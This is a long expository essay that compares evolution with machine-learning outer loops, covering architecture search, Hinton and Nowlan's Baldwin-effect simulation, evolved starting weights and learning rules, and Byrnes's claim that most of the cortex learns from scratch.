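Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, modelled their architecture search on natural selection. They used CIFAR-10, a set of colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as might be found in a child's picture book. The search worked as follows:

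1. It began with a population of 1,000 very simple networks, each with one layer and no convolutions.
2. A computer picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one and copied the other.
3. It made a random change to the copy, such as adding or removing a convolution, changing a filter's size, adding a connection that skips layers or altering the learning rate.
4. It trained the copy on 45,000 pictures, scored it on 5,000 others and returned it to the population.

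After 250 computers repeated steps 2 to 4 for days, the best network reached 94.6 percent accuracy on a separate test set. Five runs averaged 94.1 percent. These results were competitive with hand-designed networks of the time, such as ResNet (93.4 percent) and DenseNet (96.7 percent).

Real and colleagues also let each copy keep its parent's trained weights wherever the layers still matched. Children do not biologically inherit what their parents have learned, so this is closer to passing on pretrained weights than to biological evolution. Without this inheritance, every network had to learn from random weights, and accuracy fell, but only to 92.2 percent. The fall also partly reflects the training schedule, because each network's own training was too short to train a large network fully.

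In another control, the computers chose at random which networks to copy and delete, and the best network reached only 87.3 percent. Selection clearly helped, but this was a weak comparison because the random version produced many small networks that trained quickly, and in the same running time it did less than 1/400 of the computation of an average evolutionary run.

### Random search comes close

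Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested random search more fairly in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. They distinguished the search space, which is the set of layouts the program may try, from the search method that picks layouts and the evaluation method that scores them. They kept the search space of DARTS, a leading system that uses gradients to choose between layouts, but picked layouts at random.

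One of Li and Talwalkar's two tasks was to predict words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. A layout for this task had eight nodes, each of which took its input from one earlier point and applied one of four operations, so there were 8! × 4⁸, or about 2.6 billion, possible layouts. To avoid training thousands of networks separately, they trained one shared set of weights, using a different random layout for each small batch of data. They used these weights to score 2,000 random layouts, then trained the most promising from scratch. They repeated the procedure four times and fully trained the best result.

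| Task (lower is better) | Earlier random search | Li and Talwalkar's random search | DARTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, percentage of errors | 3.29 | 2.85 | 2.76 |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 59.4 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

The earlier random searches look much worse partly because they tried only 24 architectures for the images and eight for the text. The remaining differences between DARTS and random search are too small to mean much. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their text search with new random seeds, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 55.5 to 56.5, more than the gap between the two methods. Six runs on the images had an average error rate of 2.92 percent.

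Random search still involves selection, because it keeps the best of thousands of layouts, but unlike evolution it doesn't build on earlier winners. Building on winners made a large difference in Real and colleagues' very open search space but little in the narrower DARTS space, probably because people had already filled the DARTS space with good building blocks. The best of just 24 random layouts from the DARTS space had an error rate of 3.29 percent, compared with 5.4 percent for Real and colleagues' best evolved network, though the random layout also benefited from later training methods.

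Much of the gain from architecture search may therefore come from choosing the search space. Even Real and colleagues let mutations add convolutions, and chose mutations that resemble the changes a human designer might make. The search still had to find where to put the convolutions, but people had already discovered that sharing weights across an image is useful.

Machine architecture search is an incomplete model of evolution because no engineer gave evolution a list of good parts. Cell types, layered tissue and the rules by which neurons find their targets all had to evolve, and they determined which brains further mutations could produce. A mutation in a mammal today usually produces a variant of a working mammalian brain, much as a random choice in the DARTS search space usually produces a reasonable network. If the comparison holds, evolution's most valuable work may have been creating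 this search space, long before humans existed.

These experiments also don't show how much a better layout improves sample efficiency. Real and colleagues, and Li and Talwalkar, compared networks by their accuracy after training on a full data set, not by how many examples each needed to reach the same accuracy.

### Searching for the wiring of the cortex

Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026) apply architecture search to a simplified cortex in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation based on canonical cell type connectivity*. They argue that a few standard plans for wiring neuron types together, which they call blueprints, can describe much of the cortex. Evolution could then search over blueprints instead of individual connections.

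Their example has ten areas with ten cell types each and 100 neurons of each type in each area, which makes 10,000 neurons. A list of which neurons connect to which would take 100 million bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Describing connections between cell types instead takes 20,000 bits if there are four kinds of connection. If every pair of areas also has to follow one of four blueprints, the total falls to 1,000 bits: 800 for the blueprints and 200 to assign them. (These totals follow from Granier and colleagues' formulas. The paper prints 10 billion, 200,000 and 2,000, which do not.)

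Granier and colleagues then ran a small evolutionary search. Each network had 20 hidden units and learned to identify which part of a yin-yang symbol a point was in, using 10,000 examples. The program changed the wiring plan at random, let the new networks learn, and kept the best plan. It eventually found a circuit that carries out backpropagation, the standard method of working backwards from an error to find how each weight contributed to it. A larger network with the same wiring plan reached 96 percent accuracy after a million examples, as good as an ordinary network trained by backpropagation.

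In this case, a search over wiring produced a way of learning, so architecture and learning rule are not sharply separate. But before the search, Granier and colleagues had fixed the two neuron types, the two kinds of connection and how those connections change with learning, the order of the areas, and the separate forward and backward phases. The search only had to connect parts that people had designed to make backpropagation possible. The result shows that a compact wiring plan can specify a powerful learner, but it reveals much less about how evolution could have found the parts.

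### Can a slow search design a learning algorithm?

The writer Gwern Branwen objected to a similar limit in Byrnes's post, which said that people invented every well-known learning algorithm and that automated searches merely adjust settings. Branwen replied that Byrnes had ignored research on evolving the algorithms themselves. For example, in 2021 an evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues arrived at temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction of future reward using the next one.

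Byrnes answered that an outer loop is slow and so yields few bits of information, enough to choose well among variants of a human design but not to do most of the designing. He would have to write perhaps thousands of lines of ordinary code to run the algorithm that Co-Reyes and colleagues found. The search supplied only the loss function, which he calculated to contain at most 104 bits. The search could find temporal-difference learning because the researchers had made sure that their search language could express existing algorithms.

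Branwen is right that a search can find a learning rule, and 104 bits is a substantial choice, equivalent to picking one option from as many as 2¹⁰⁴ (about 2 × 10³¹). But most of the complete algorithm came from people, as Byrnes rightly says.

A rough calculation shows why he expects so few bits. Keeping the better of two designs provides at most one bit, and keeping the best of 1,000 provides about ten. If each design has to learn for a month before anyone can score it, ten years allow 120 rounds. Even with 1,000 designs running side by side, the search would gain at most about 1,200 bits. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, drew on many gigabytes of information during training because it could learn from every step of every game.

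This limits engineers much more than it limits evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years and enormous populations. Byrnes says that evolution produced the human brain's algorithm from scratch. His reply to Branwen is therefore a reason to doubt that engineers will copy evolution's method, but it is compatible with evolution having produced a sophisticated learning algorithm.

Another commenter thought Byrnes was underestimating how much of the brain's structure an outer search would have to determine, given that the human cortex has hundreds of regions. Byrnes guessed that the regions mostly do the same kind of job, predicting one set of signals from another, with different inputs and settings. He estimated that specifying all this would take hundreds or low thousands of bits. Granier and colleagues' scheme suggests a higher figure. For 180 areas, a number Byrnes mentions, assigning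 one of four blueprints to every pair would take about 65,000 bits, which is still only about eight kilobytes.

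## Evolution as an outer loop that tunes the learning algorithm

Granier and colleagues scored each wiring plan by how well a network performed after it had learned, but their search could change only the layout. In the meta-learning comparison, evolution can change everything a newborn inherits, including the learning rule, so natural selection could have improved fast learning directly.

In the notation of the first section, evolution looks for the best genome g:

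best g = argmax over g of E_D [ F( Learn(w0, a, u, r, s; D) ) ]

The genome fixes the five inherited terms, E_D is an average over the lives an individual might lead, and F is fitness, the expected number of offspring. What an adult has learned affects F, and therefore how many copies of g reach the next generation. But it does not change g, so each child starts again from w0.

As written, the formula counts only how well the adult performs. It would not matter whether learning took a week or a year. Real animals have to survive the time in between, which is why selection can favour fast learners. The philosopher Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, models this with a young bird that has to identify a series of predators. Each failure kills it with probability ε. Its average fitness is then

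log F = log(offspring if it survives) + (number of failures) × log(1 − ε)

Since log(1 − ε) is negative, every mistake in childhood lowers fitness. Suppose ε, the chance that a mistake is fatal, is 1 percent, and two birds both learn to judge predators perfectly, one after 20 mistakes and the other after 100. The first has an 82 percent chance of reaching adulthood and the second 37 percent, so the faster learner passes on more than twice as many copies of its genes on average.

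A bird could make fewer mistakes either by being born with useful knowledge or by learning faster. In Grimmer's example, the predators change from one generation to the next, so inherited knowledge of the parents' predators would be of little use and selection has to act on learning itself. If the predators stayed the same for thousands of generations, the bird could do better by recognising them at birth.

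### The Baldwin effect

When the environment stays the same, a trait can become innate because earlier generations learned it. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. Animals that can learn a useful trait survive, and among their descendants selection favours those that need to learn less of it. The philosopher David Papineau notes that the effect sounds like Lamarckism, the idea that parents pass on traits they acquire during life, but Baldwin was looking for a Darwinian mechanism.

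*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates a deliberately extreme case of this. An organism has 20 possible neural connections, each controlled by one gene. The gene sets the connection correctly, sets it incorrectly or leaves it open for the organism to set during its life. Only one combination of all 20 settings is useful. Organisms learn by trying random settings for their open connections, up to 1,000 times, and stop if they find the right combination. Each of the 1,000 organisms in the first generation has, on average, a quarter of its connections set correctly, a quarter set incorrectly and half left open.

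Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the fitness rule as

F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i)/1000

where i is the number of guesses the organism needed. An organism born with all 20 connections right scores 20, one that succeeds on its hundredth guess scores 18.1, and one that never succeeds scores 1. Parents produce offspring in proportion to these scores, and each child combines genes from two parents. Children inherit open genes as open, whatever settings their parents found.

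If there are no open genes, and right and wrong genes are equally common, an organism has all 20 right with probability (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. A population of 1,000 would produce such an organism about every thousand generations. Near misses do not help the search, because an organism with 19 right genes is no fitter than one with none.

With open genes, an organism can succeed if none of its genes are wrong, which has probability 0.75²⁰, or 0.32 percent. If q of its genes are open, each guess works with probability 1/2^q, and the chance of success within 1,000 guesses is 1 − (1 − 1/2^q)¹⁰⁰⁰. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, set q to ten, the population average, and estimated about two successful organisms per generation. That is too high for the first generation, because organisms with no wrong genes have more open ones, 13.3 on average. Averaging over every possible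 q gives an organism a 0.056 percent chance of success overall, or roughly one success every two generations, which is still nearly 600 times as often as without learning.

The table shows how an organism with no wrong genes fares. The fitness figures are Harvey's.

| Open genes | Combinations to try | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 20.0 |
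| 5 | 32 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.0 |

Learning turns an isolated fitness peak into a slope, so selection can favor partial progress. An organism with ten open genes, for example, gains 48 percent in fitness if one of them becomes fixed correctly. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that wrong genes vanish from the population within about 20 generations.

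Some open genes remain. Hinton and Nowlan's explanation was that an organism can set its last few switches in a handful of guesses, so it gains little from having them fixed genetically. Belew calculated that going from six open genes to five improves an organism's prospects by only about 3 percent, but he thought the open genes would still disappear eventually. Harvey showed that they often cannot. The first successful organism leaves so many descendants that half or more of the population's genes typically come from it within ten generations, and its open genes spread along with its right ones. By then selection is weak, and genetic drift (random change in how common a gene is) can leave a position open in every organism. Without mutation, the right gene cannot then return. After 500 generations, 19 of Harvey's 20 runs had at least one position that was open in every organism.

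Hinton and Nowlan's simulations never found the right combination without learning, and they concluded that learning makes such problems much easier for evolution. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, call this claim untenable. They calculate that in an infinite asexual population, the right combination takes over in about 15 generations without learning. But an infinite population contains that combination from the start, at a frequency of about one in a trillion, so the calculation shows how fast the combination spreads, not how long a small population takes to find it.

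Santos and colleagues also argue that a finite, sexual population can solve the problem. Hinton and Nowlan had thought that mating would break up the right combination of genes, leaving a perfect organism with fewer than one perfect child on average. A rough calculation suggests that the number depends on how many of the other organisms' genes are already right. A perfect organism with 20 times the usual fitness has about 39 children. If each child takes a block of genes from each parent, about two of the 39 will be perfect when half of the other organisms' genes are right, but only 0.7 when a quarter are. Selection can also reward partial progress without learning. In Houghton's version, which has no learning, a group of four succeeds if its members have all the right genes between them, and right genes still spread quickly.

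Santos and colleagues add that there seems to be no clear empirical evidence of the Baldwin effect in nature. That matters less for the comparison with meta-learning, because the dispute is about whether learning speeds up evolution, while the comparison depends on evolution speeding up learning. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms do evolve to learn faster, but only on one problem. An organism with five open genes needs about 32 guesses to solve it. If the right combination changed at random, the same organism, with its other 15 genes fixed, would have a one in 32,768 chance of being able to learn the new one.

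Even for this simple kind of learning, an organism must inherit the ability to recognise when it has found the right settings. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability must come before the Baldwin effect. It belongs to r in the notation, which fits Sutskever's suggestion that evolution supplied ways of judging success.

### Evolving the starting weights of a network

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (eLife, 2026) tested how modern neural networks change when they are selected for their performance after training. A network's starting weights served as its genes. In each generation, they trained every network briefly by gradient descent, scored the trained versions and picked parents from the best three. They then discarded what the parents had learned and made children by adding small random changes to the parents'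 starting weights.

One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary gradient descent and ordinary evolution, in which networks do not learn during their lives, both produced networks that balanced it for all 1,000. After 2,000 generations of evolution combined with learning, the network lasted an average of 5.3 steps, no better than an untrained network's 6.9. But unlike an untrained network, it had a distribution of actions close to that of the successful evolved network, and it moved the cart in the same direction as the successful networks more often than chance would predict.

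The other task was to learn facts about plants and animals, for example that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. After 4,000 generations, the networks' error before a full round of training was at least as high as at the start. But when Midler and Vazquez trained them fully, networks from the last generation took an average of 148 passes through the data to reach more than 99 percent accuracy, compared with 1,597 for networks with no evolution behind them.

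This is almost exactly the pattern that distinguishes faster learning from a head start. The learning rule stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came entirely from w0. With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes of training for each, the outer loop used about 40 million passes to save about 1,450 per lifetime, so the savings would match the passes used only after about 28,000 lifetimes. Evolution can make up for this much training because the savings recur over so many lifetimes.

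The evidence for a general gain in learning speed is thin. Midler and Vazquez measured the tenfold speed-up only on the task that the networks had evolved to learn, so it may be limited to that task, as it was for Hinton and Nowlan's organisms. The figure of 148 also has a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that it comes from training one evolved network repeatedly, not from separate evolutionary runs.

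The public reviews in eLife raise further problems. One reviewer asked for a control in which networks train briefly, receive random changes and repeat, with no selection at all. Without this control, it is unclear how much selection contributes. The same reviewer thought it implausible that a genome could carry a complete set of weights, and suggested evolving networks on many tasks and then testing them on a specific one. The other reviewer suspected that evolution had simply pushed the network's internal responses to different items far apart. Training would then be easier, because the network would only have to learn the right labels for items it already distinguished.

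That reviewer mainly criticized the method as a rediscovery. Midler and Vazquez had described earlier simulations, including Hinton and Nowlan's, as passing learned weights to the next generation. The reviewer correctly replied that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms inherit only initial conditions. In 2017 Finn and colleagues introduced MAML, which uses gradients to tune starting weights for fast learning. Fernando and colleagues used evolution for this outer step with deep networks in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018), and Song and colleagues replaced MAML's outer gradients with an evolutionary method in 2020. The reviewer also pointed to *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (1990), in which Keesing and Stork appear to show that the benefit depends strongly on how much each network learns.

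eLife's own assessment calls the study "useful" and its evidence "incomplete", and says its novelty is unclear. The August version is marked as not revised and carries no reply from Midler and Vazquez. If the reviewer is right, the study deserves less credit for its method, but the basic finding gains support, because several groups have found that selection on learned performance can produce starting weights that learn quickly.

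### Slow learning that produces fast learning within one life

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed an outer loop that operates within an animal's lifetime rather than through evolution. In their account, the chemical messenger dopamine slowly adjusts synapses in the prefrontal cortex. After practice on many related tasks, the activity of this network comes to work as a second learning algorithm, much faster than the one that trained it.

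Wang and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks with recurrent connections, which let activity carry information from one moment to the next. In one family of tasks, the network chose between two options with unknown chances of reward, which varied from task to task. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly trained the network's weights over many such tasks. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new tasks from the same family. It still tried both options and settled on the better one. Since the weights could no longer change, this learning must have happened in the network's activity, much as a language model learns from examples in its prompt.

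The network also reproduced an old result from the psychologist Harry Harlow. Harlow had monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. After several trials with the same pair, he switched to a new one. At first the monkeys learned each pair gradually. After hundreds of pairs, they nearly always needed only a single trial, because they had learned that the food stayed with the same object.

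Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019) reviewed such work in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* and gave two reasons why deep reinforcement learning needs so much data. It changes weights in small steps, since large ones would overwrite earlier learning, and it starts with weak inductive biases, so it has to consider too many possible solutions. They concluded that a slow outer process can supply the biases that a fast inner learner needs. Learners that store individual events and reuse them later also need slow learning first, to tell which past events resemble the present one.

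The outer loop in Wang and colleagues' experiments corresponds to an animal's own practice, so the experiments are not evidence that evolution acts as an outer loop, though it could. In the notation, the genome supplies a slow learning rule u, a recurrent architecture a and a reward r, and the fast learner exists only in the weights that years of experience produce. Harlow's monkeys fit this well, since if they had inherited the ability to learn such problems in one trial, they should have shown it on the first pair. For skills like this, adults may learn quickly because they had a long childhood. Evolution would still be needed to explain why the childhood itself requires so little data.

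### A learning rule that a machine discovered

If evolution improved the learning rule itself, and not just the starting weights, an artificial outer loop should be able to do the same. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) describes the search that Byrnes and Branwen argued about. When started from DQN, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action, the search found improved variants that transferred to new games. The earlier *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) went further by letting a machine discover both what an agent should predict and how to learn from the predictions. The resulting rule, trained only on toy problems, transferred to Atari video games with some success.

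*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes a later, larger project in which the learning rule is itself a neural network, called the meta-network. It takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets towards which the agent adjusts. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are not useful at first. A large population of agents then plays different games, all learning from the same meta-network. The system estimates how well they do and works backwards through their learning to find which small change to the meta-network would have raised their rewards. After many rounds of this, Oh and colleagues freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

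The rule discovered from 57 Atari games is called Disco57. According to a summary of the Nature paper, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it scored 13.86 on Atari and beat earlier hand-designed rules. The score is the average of the middle half of results, on a scale where 1 usually means human-level play. Disco57 also worked on sets of games not used to discover it, including ProcGen, whose levels are randomly generated. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered from 103 games and was stronger still. It also handled unfamiliar games with very different observations and actions, such as NetHack. Agents learned to make some predictions that had no counterpart in existing methods and anticipated events such as large rewards.

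Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores, and that Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best form.

These results are the clearest evidence that an outer loop can produce a good learning rule. New agents start with no knowledge of the games, so the benefit they get from the discovery comes through u. The results also weaken Byrnes's argument that an outer loop is too slow to design much of an algorithm. His estimate assumed that each lifetime provides little more information than which design was best, whereas Oh and colleagues' method calculates a direction of improvement for every weight in the meta-network. But natural selection cannot work backwards through an animal's learning to calculate such a direction, so the results are better evidence of what engineers can do than of what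 evolution did.

It is also unclear how much the discovered rules improve sample efficiency. By Gaspard's account, Oh and colleagues' published Atari test gave each agent 200 million steps per game. Even at 60 steps a second, that is more than five weeks of non-stop play. In Gaspard's own small test, new agents trained for 4 million steps on each of six games and control problems. Disco103 beat DQN on two and lost on four. The test was not quite fair, because Disco103 came from training with images, while Gaspard's agents were small networks that read numbers from the game's memory or state.

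Gaspard was mainly testing whether an outer loop needs games designed by people. The training games in *GREMLIN* are random neural networks, which determine how the state changes after each action and how much reward follows. Gaspard kept 16 on which an existing algorithm could learn something that simple repeated actions could not achieve. The resulting rule was better than the untrained meta-network on all 26 games in the study, including six designed by people, but it scored below DQN on all six. It was also slow. On a task of swinging a jointed arm upwards, its agents had almost never succeeded after 500,000 steps, by which time DQN was near its best. The outer loop had used only 225 million steps, less than 1 percent of what Disco57 needed, so a longer run might do better. Oh and colleagues found that their rules improved with more varied games. If the same is true of evolution, the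 variety of environments in which animals' ancestors lived may explain much of their general learning ability.

### A neutral test for nativists and empiricists

Nativists hold that the mind has rich innate structure for particular subjects, such as language, while empiricists think that most of what people know comes from general-purpose learning. Grimmer argues that the success of neural networks does not favour empiricism, despite appearances, because engineers build empiricist assumptions into them. They begin with random weights and apply a hand-written, general-purpose learning rule to a great deal of data, so they never test the nativist alternative.

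Grimmer proposes letting a simulated evolution choose both the starting weights, w0, and the learning rule. The result would support nativism if the population evolved to store information about its world in w0 or evolved a rule that can learn only certain things, and empiricism if it evolved a rule that can learn almost anything. The simulation would also let empiricists study where a general learning rule comes from instead of assuming one.

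To make such simulations practical, Grimmer derives how the average genome φ of a lineage changes from one generation to the next:

new φ = φ + σ² × ∇log F(φ) + noise

Here ∇log F is the direction in which log fitness rises fastest, and σ² is the amount of genetic variation, which acts as evolution's learning rate. Buckman also links evolution to gradient descent, but Grimmer applies the link to a genome that sets up a learner. Researchers could then use ordinary gradient methods for the outer loop. The derivation assumes continuously varying genes, little variation within the lineage and asexual reproduction, so it leaves out mating, which was very important in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

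Grimmer also points out that someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, roughly the age of modern human behaviour, would hear 730 billion words, which is close to the scale on which language models first became impressive. The parallel is weak because hardly any of those words could affect the genome. If selection kept the best of 1,000 designs in each generation, it would gain ten bits per generation, or about five kilobytes over the roughly 4,000 generations in that period, whereas 730 billion words fill several terabytes.

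The proposed test is fairer than standard training, but the person who runs it can still decide the outcome by choosing the settings. A stable world and a large genome, for example, both favour innate knowledge. The test would be neutral only if these settings matched the conditions in which people evolved. Grimmer suggests a similar contest for language, in which the outer loop may use any amount of text, but each inner learner gets only as much as a child would and has to learn a language that the outer loop was not trained on.

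## The view that the cortex learns from scratch

Byrnes treats parts of the brain separately, whereas nativists and empiricists usually argue about the mind as a whole. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post he last revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume becomes useful only through learning. The rest works from birth and contains the animal's instincts.

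A brain region learns from scratch, in Byrnes's sense, if its first outputs help the animal no more often than chance. A network with random weights meets this definition, and so does an empty flash drive. For neuroscientists, Byrnes offers the hippocampus as an analogy. Recalling memories is valuable, but a newborn has none to recall. He regards the whole cortex as a far more elaborate memory of this kind, which can store webs of connected patterns but starts with nothing useful in it.

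The learning regions are the cortex (in which Byrnes includes the hippocampus and part of the amygdala), the cerebellum, and the striatum, a group of deeper structures that help select actions. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 percent of the brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10 percent. The regions that work from birth are mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which controls hunger, body temperature and hormones. Byrnes first put the learning share at 96 percent and lowered it in 2024 after deciding he had included too much. He still expects a few small exceptions. Birth is also only a rough starting point, because a fetus can already learn from sounds and its own movements.

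### What the hypothesis does not say

Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch is only about w0, in the notation of the first section. The genome can still specify the architecture, the learning rules, how fast each area learns at each age, and how an area turns its inputs into outputs, so he does not think that the cortex is a blank slate. Even a cortex with 50,000 very different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts would fit his definition, though he doubts that the real one is like that.

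Byrnes also does not favour nurture over nature. Mice, for example, have an innate brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run away. Learning can also produce behaviour that most people would call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can tell a good song from a bad one but contains no instructions for singing. The learning regions try out sounds, the brainstem rewards the better ones, and the bird eventually sings well.

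In real songbirds, the part of the brain that evaluates the song also has to learn, because it compares the bird's singing with the remembered song of a tutor. In *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, Marblestone explains that dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to that song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so the bird performs the song without changing it.

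As Byrnes's imaginary bird illustrates, an animal that develops the typical behaviour of its species without a teacher may have inherited the skill, or it may have inherited only a reward, r, and learned the skill by practising. To tell which, biologists have to know how well the animal performs on its first attempts.

The third confusion is with plasticity, the brain's general capacity to change. Byrnes points out that almost any program contains values that change, such as the player's health in a video game. Some innate circuits contain such values too. One in the mouse hypothalamus in effect counts victories, making a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. Another makes a rat hungrier for salt if it has repeatedly run dangerously short. The superior colliculus, a brainstem region, keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements lined up, and Byrnes guesses that it might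 need about eight adjustable numbers to do so. A learning algorithm may adjust millions of numbers and would probably work better with more, whereas it makes no sense to ask whether a bigger victory counter would work better.

### An innate teacher

Byrnes calls the regions that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem and the rest the Steering Subsystem. In the next post of the series, *Two subsystems*, he compares the Steering Subsystem to business logic, which is code that directly carries out specific requirements. For example, one rule might raise goosebumps when an animal is cold, and another might make it feel hungry when it needs food, reduce its fertility and start rewarding the cortex for finding food.

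These rewards explain how species with the same cortical learning algorithm can end up so different. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a person's might reward gaining social status, so each would learn what its species needs.

The division also explains why mammals process what they see twice, in the visual cortex and in the superior colliculus. Byrnes says that he would build a machine the same way, although the neuroscientist David Linden regards the duplication as clumsy design. Suppose that a mouse needs to flee when a dark shape expands overhead. Its visual cortex may learn to detect such shapes, but which neurons do so depends on what each mouse learns, so genes cannot connect those neurons to an escape circuit. Genes can connect the circuit to a detector in the superior colliculus, because that detector develops in the same place in every mouse. The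 visual cortex is still useful because it can learn to recognize things too specific for evolution to build in, such as one particular tree.

Byrnes also compares species. The telencephalon, the part of the brain containing the cortex and striatum, takes up 87 percent of brain volume in people, 79 percent in chimpanzees, 51 percent in chickens and 22 percent in frogs. This is decent evidence that flexible behaviour needs a large telencephalon, but it is not evidence for or against the claim that the telencephalon starts out useless.

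### One algorithm or many

Byrnes does not know how many neuroscientists agree with him, because few ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He names Randall O'Reilly as a supporter and expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to disagree.

One of Byrnes's arguments starts from cortical uniformity, the idea that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. He thinks a researcher who fully understood one area would be well on the way to understanding the others. The areas differ in their settings, inputs and objectives, as copies of one machine-learning program can. Most of the human cortex has six layers and some has three, but the brain also contains intermediate forms, and he argues that two unrelated algorithms would not blend so smoothly.

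Yet an adult's cortex handles vision, movement, planning and language. Learning from scratch can explain how a uniform cortex does all of this, because one algorithm can learn very different skills from different data. For example, transformers, the networks behind language models, can also learn to generate images or control robots.

Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, reject the premise that the cortex repeats a single circuit. They note that nearly four decades after researchers proposed such a circuit, there was still no consensus that it existed. In an accompanying *Frequently Asked Questions* (2014), they suggest that the cortex contains many kinds of circuit for different basic operations. Visual areas might specialise in recognising patterns, motor areas in ordering actions, and the prefrontal cortex in holding information in mind. Another operation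 is variable binding, which ties a placeholder, such as the subject of a sentence, to a particular word.

Marcus and colleagues support this with differences in anatomy:

| Feature | Sensory areas | Frontal and motor areas |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest inhibitory neurons | one type, about 75 percent, in the primary visual cortex | another type, about 45 percent, in the prefrontal cortex |
| Spines (sites that receive input) on each large neuron | far fewer in the primary visual cortex | up to 23 times as many in the prefrontal cortex |
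| Main local connections | upwards, from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3 and from layer 5 to layer 2 | downwards, from layer 2 to layer 5, in the motor cortex |
| Effect of repeated use on excitatory synapses | usually a brief weakening | a brief strengthening at some frontal synapses |

Byrnes accepts such differences but regards them as settings and architecture. This is plausible for the number of spines, since engineers also vary the number of inputs to a unit, but less plausible for a dedicated circuit for variable binding. However, nobody has established that the cortex contains such a circuit. Marcus and colleagues list several rival theories of how the brain might bind variables, and call their own list of operations a preliminary guess.

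Even if they are right about diversity, the cortex could still learn from scratch, since Byrnes's definition allows any number of learning algorithms. To rule this out, they would have to show that some of these circuits are useful before learning. They say only that biology can build different circuits before experience.

Even if the cortex is uniform, that would not show that it learns from scratch, though Byrnes says he cannot see how uniformity would make sense otherwise. A transformer trained on text and another trained on music run the same algorithm with different weights. A newborn's cortex could in principle also run one algorithm everywhere but start with useful weights in each area. The genome may be too small to hold those weights, which is a better objection to this possibility than uniformity is.

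Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2014 critique, now supports Byrnes's two-part picture, though he calls it "far from validated in its details". He cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution produced many specific rules in those regions and a more general learner in the cortex. But a cortex with few cell types could still start with useful connections between them.

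### Scaffolding for places and faces

Zador also takes the idea of a standard cortical circuit seriously, but he thinks innate circuits provide a scaffold for what an animal learns. His example of place cells fits both views. He describes a rat's inborn tendency to form maps as scaffolding, but Byrnes could describe it as an innate learning algorithm.

The two views differ more clearly on faces. People have a cortical area that specialises in faces, and those who lose it are permanently worse at recognising them. Zador suggests that the area's circuitry is innate and that each person uses it to learn particular faces. Similarly, he suggests that innate circuits in the language areas could help a child quickly learn a particular vocabulary and grammar.

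Byrnes complains that Zador treats the brain as a single unit and does not consider that the cortex might learn very differently from the brainstem. On Byrnes's account, a brainstem circuit forces a baby to pay attention to faces, and the cortex develops its expertise through exposure to so many of them. We cannot tell from the effects of brain damage in adults whether this expertise is innate or learned, because a brain area can become indispensable through learning. Experiments on faces early in life are more relevant.

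### Random mixing and preset weights

Byrnes's most distinctive argument concerns pattern separation, in which a large layer of neurons mixes its inputs in many random combinations. Suppose that an animal should respond to smell A alone or smell B alone, but not to both together. A neuron that simply adds weighted signals from A and B cannot do this, because if each smell is enough to trigger it, the two together will trigger it too. Now let many small neurons called granule cells sample the inputs at random. By luck, one of them will fire only when both smells are present. The output neuron can then calculate

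response = A + B − 2 × (A and B)

which gives 1 for either smell alone and 0 for both or neither. The animal has to learn only these last weights. An engineer would probably train the mixing layer as well, but this requires passing error signals back through several layers, which is difficult or perhaps impossible for real neurons. Random mixing gives some of the benefit of an extra layer without that difficulty.

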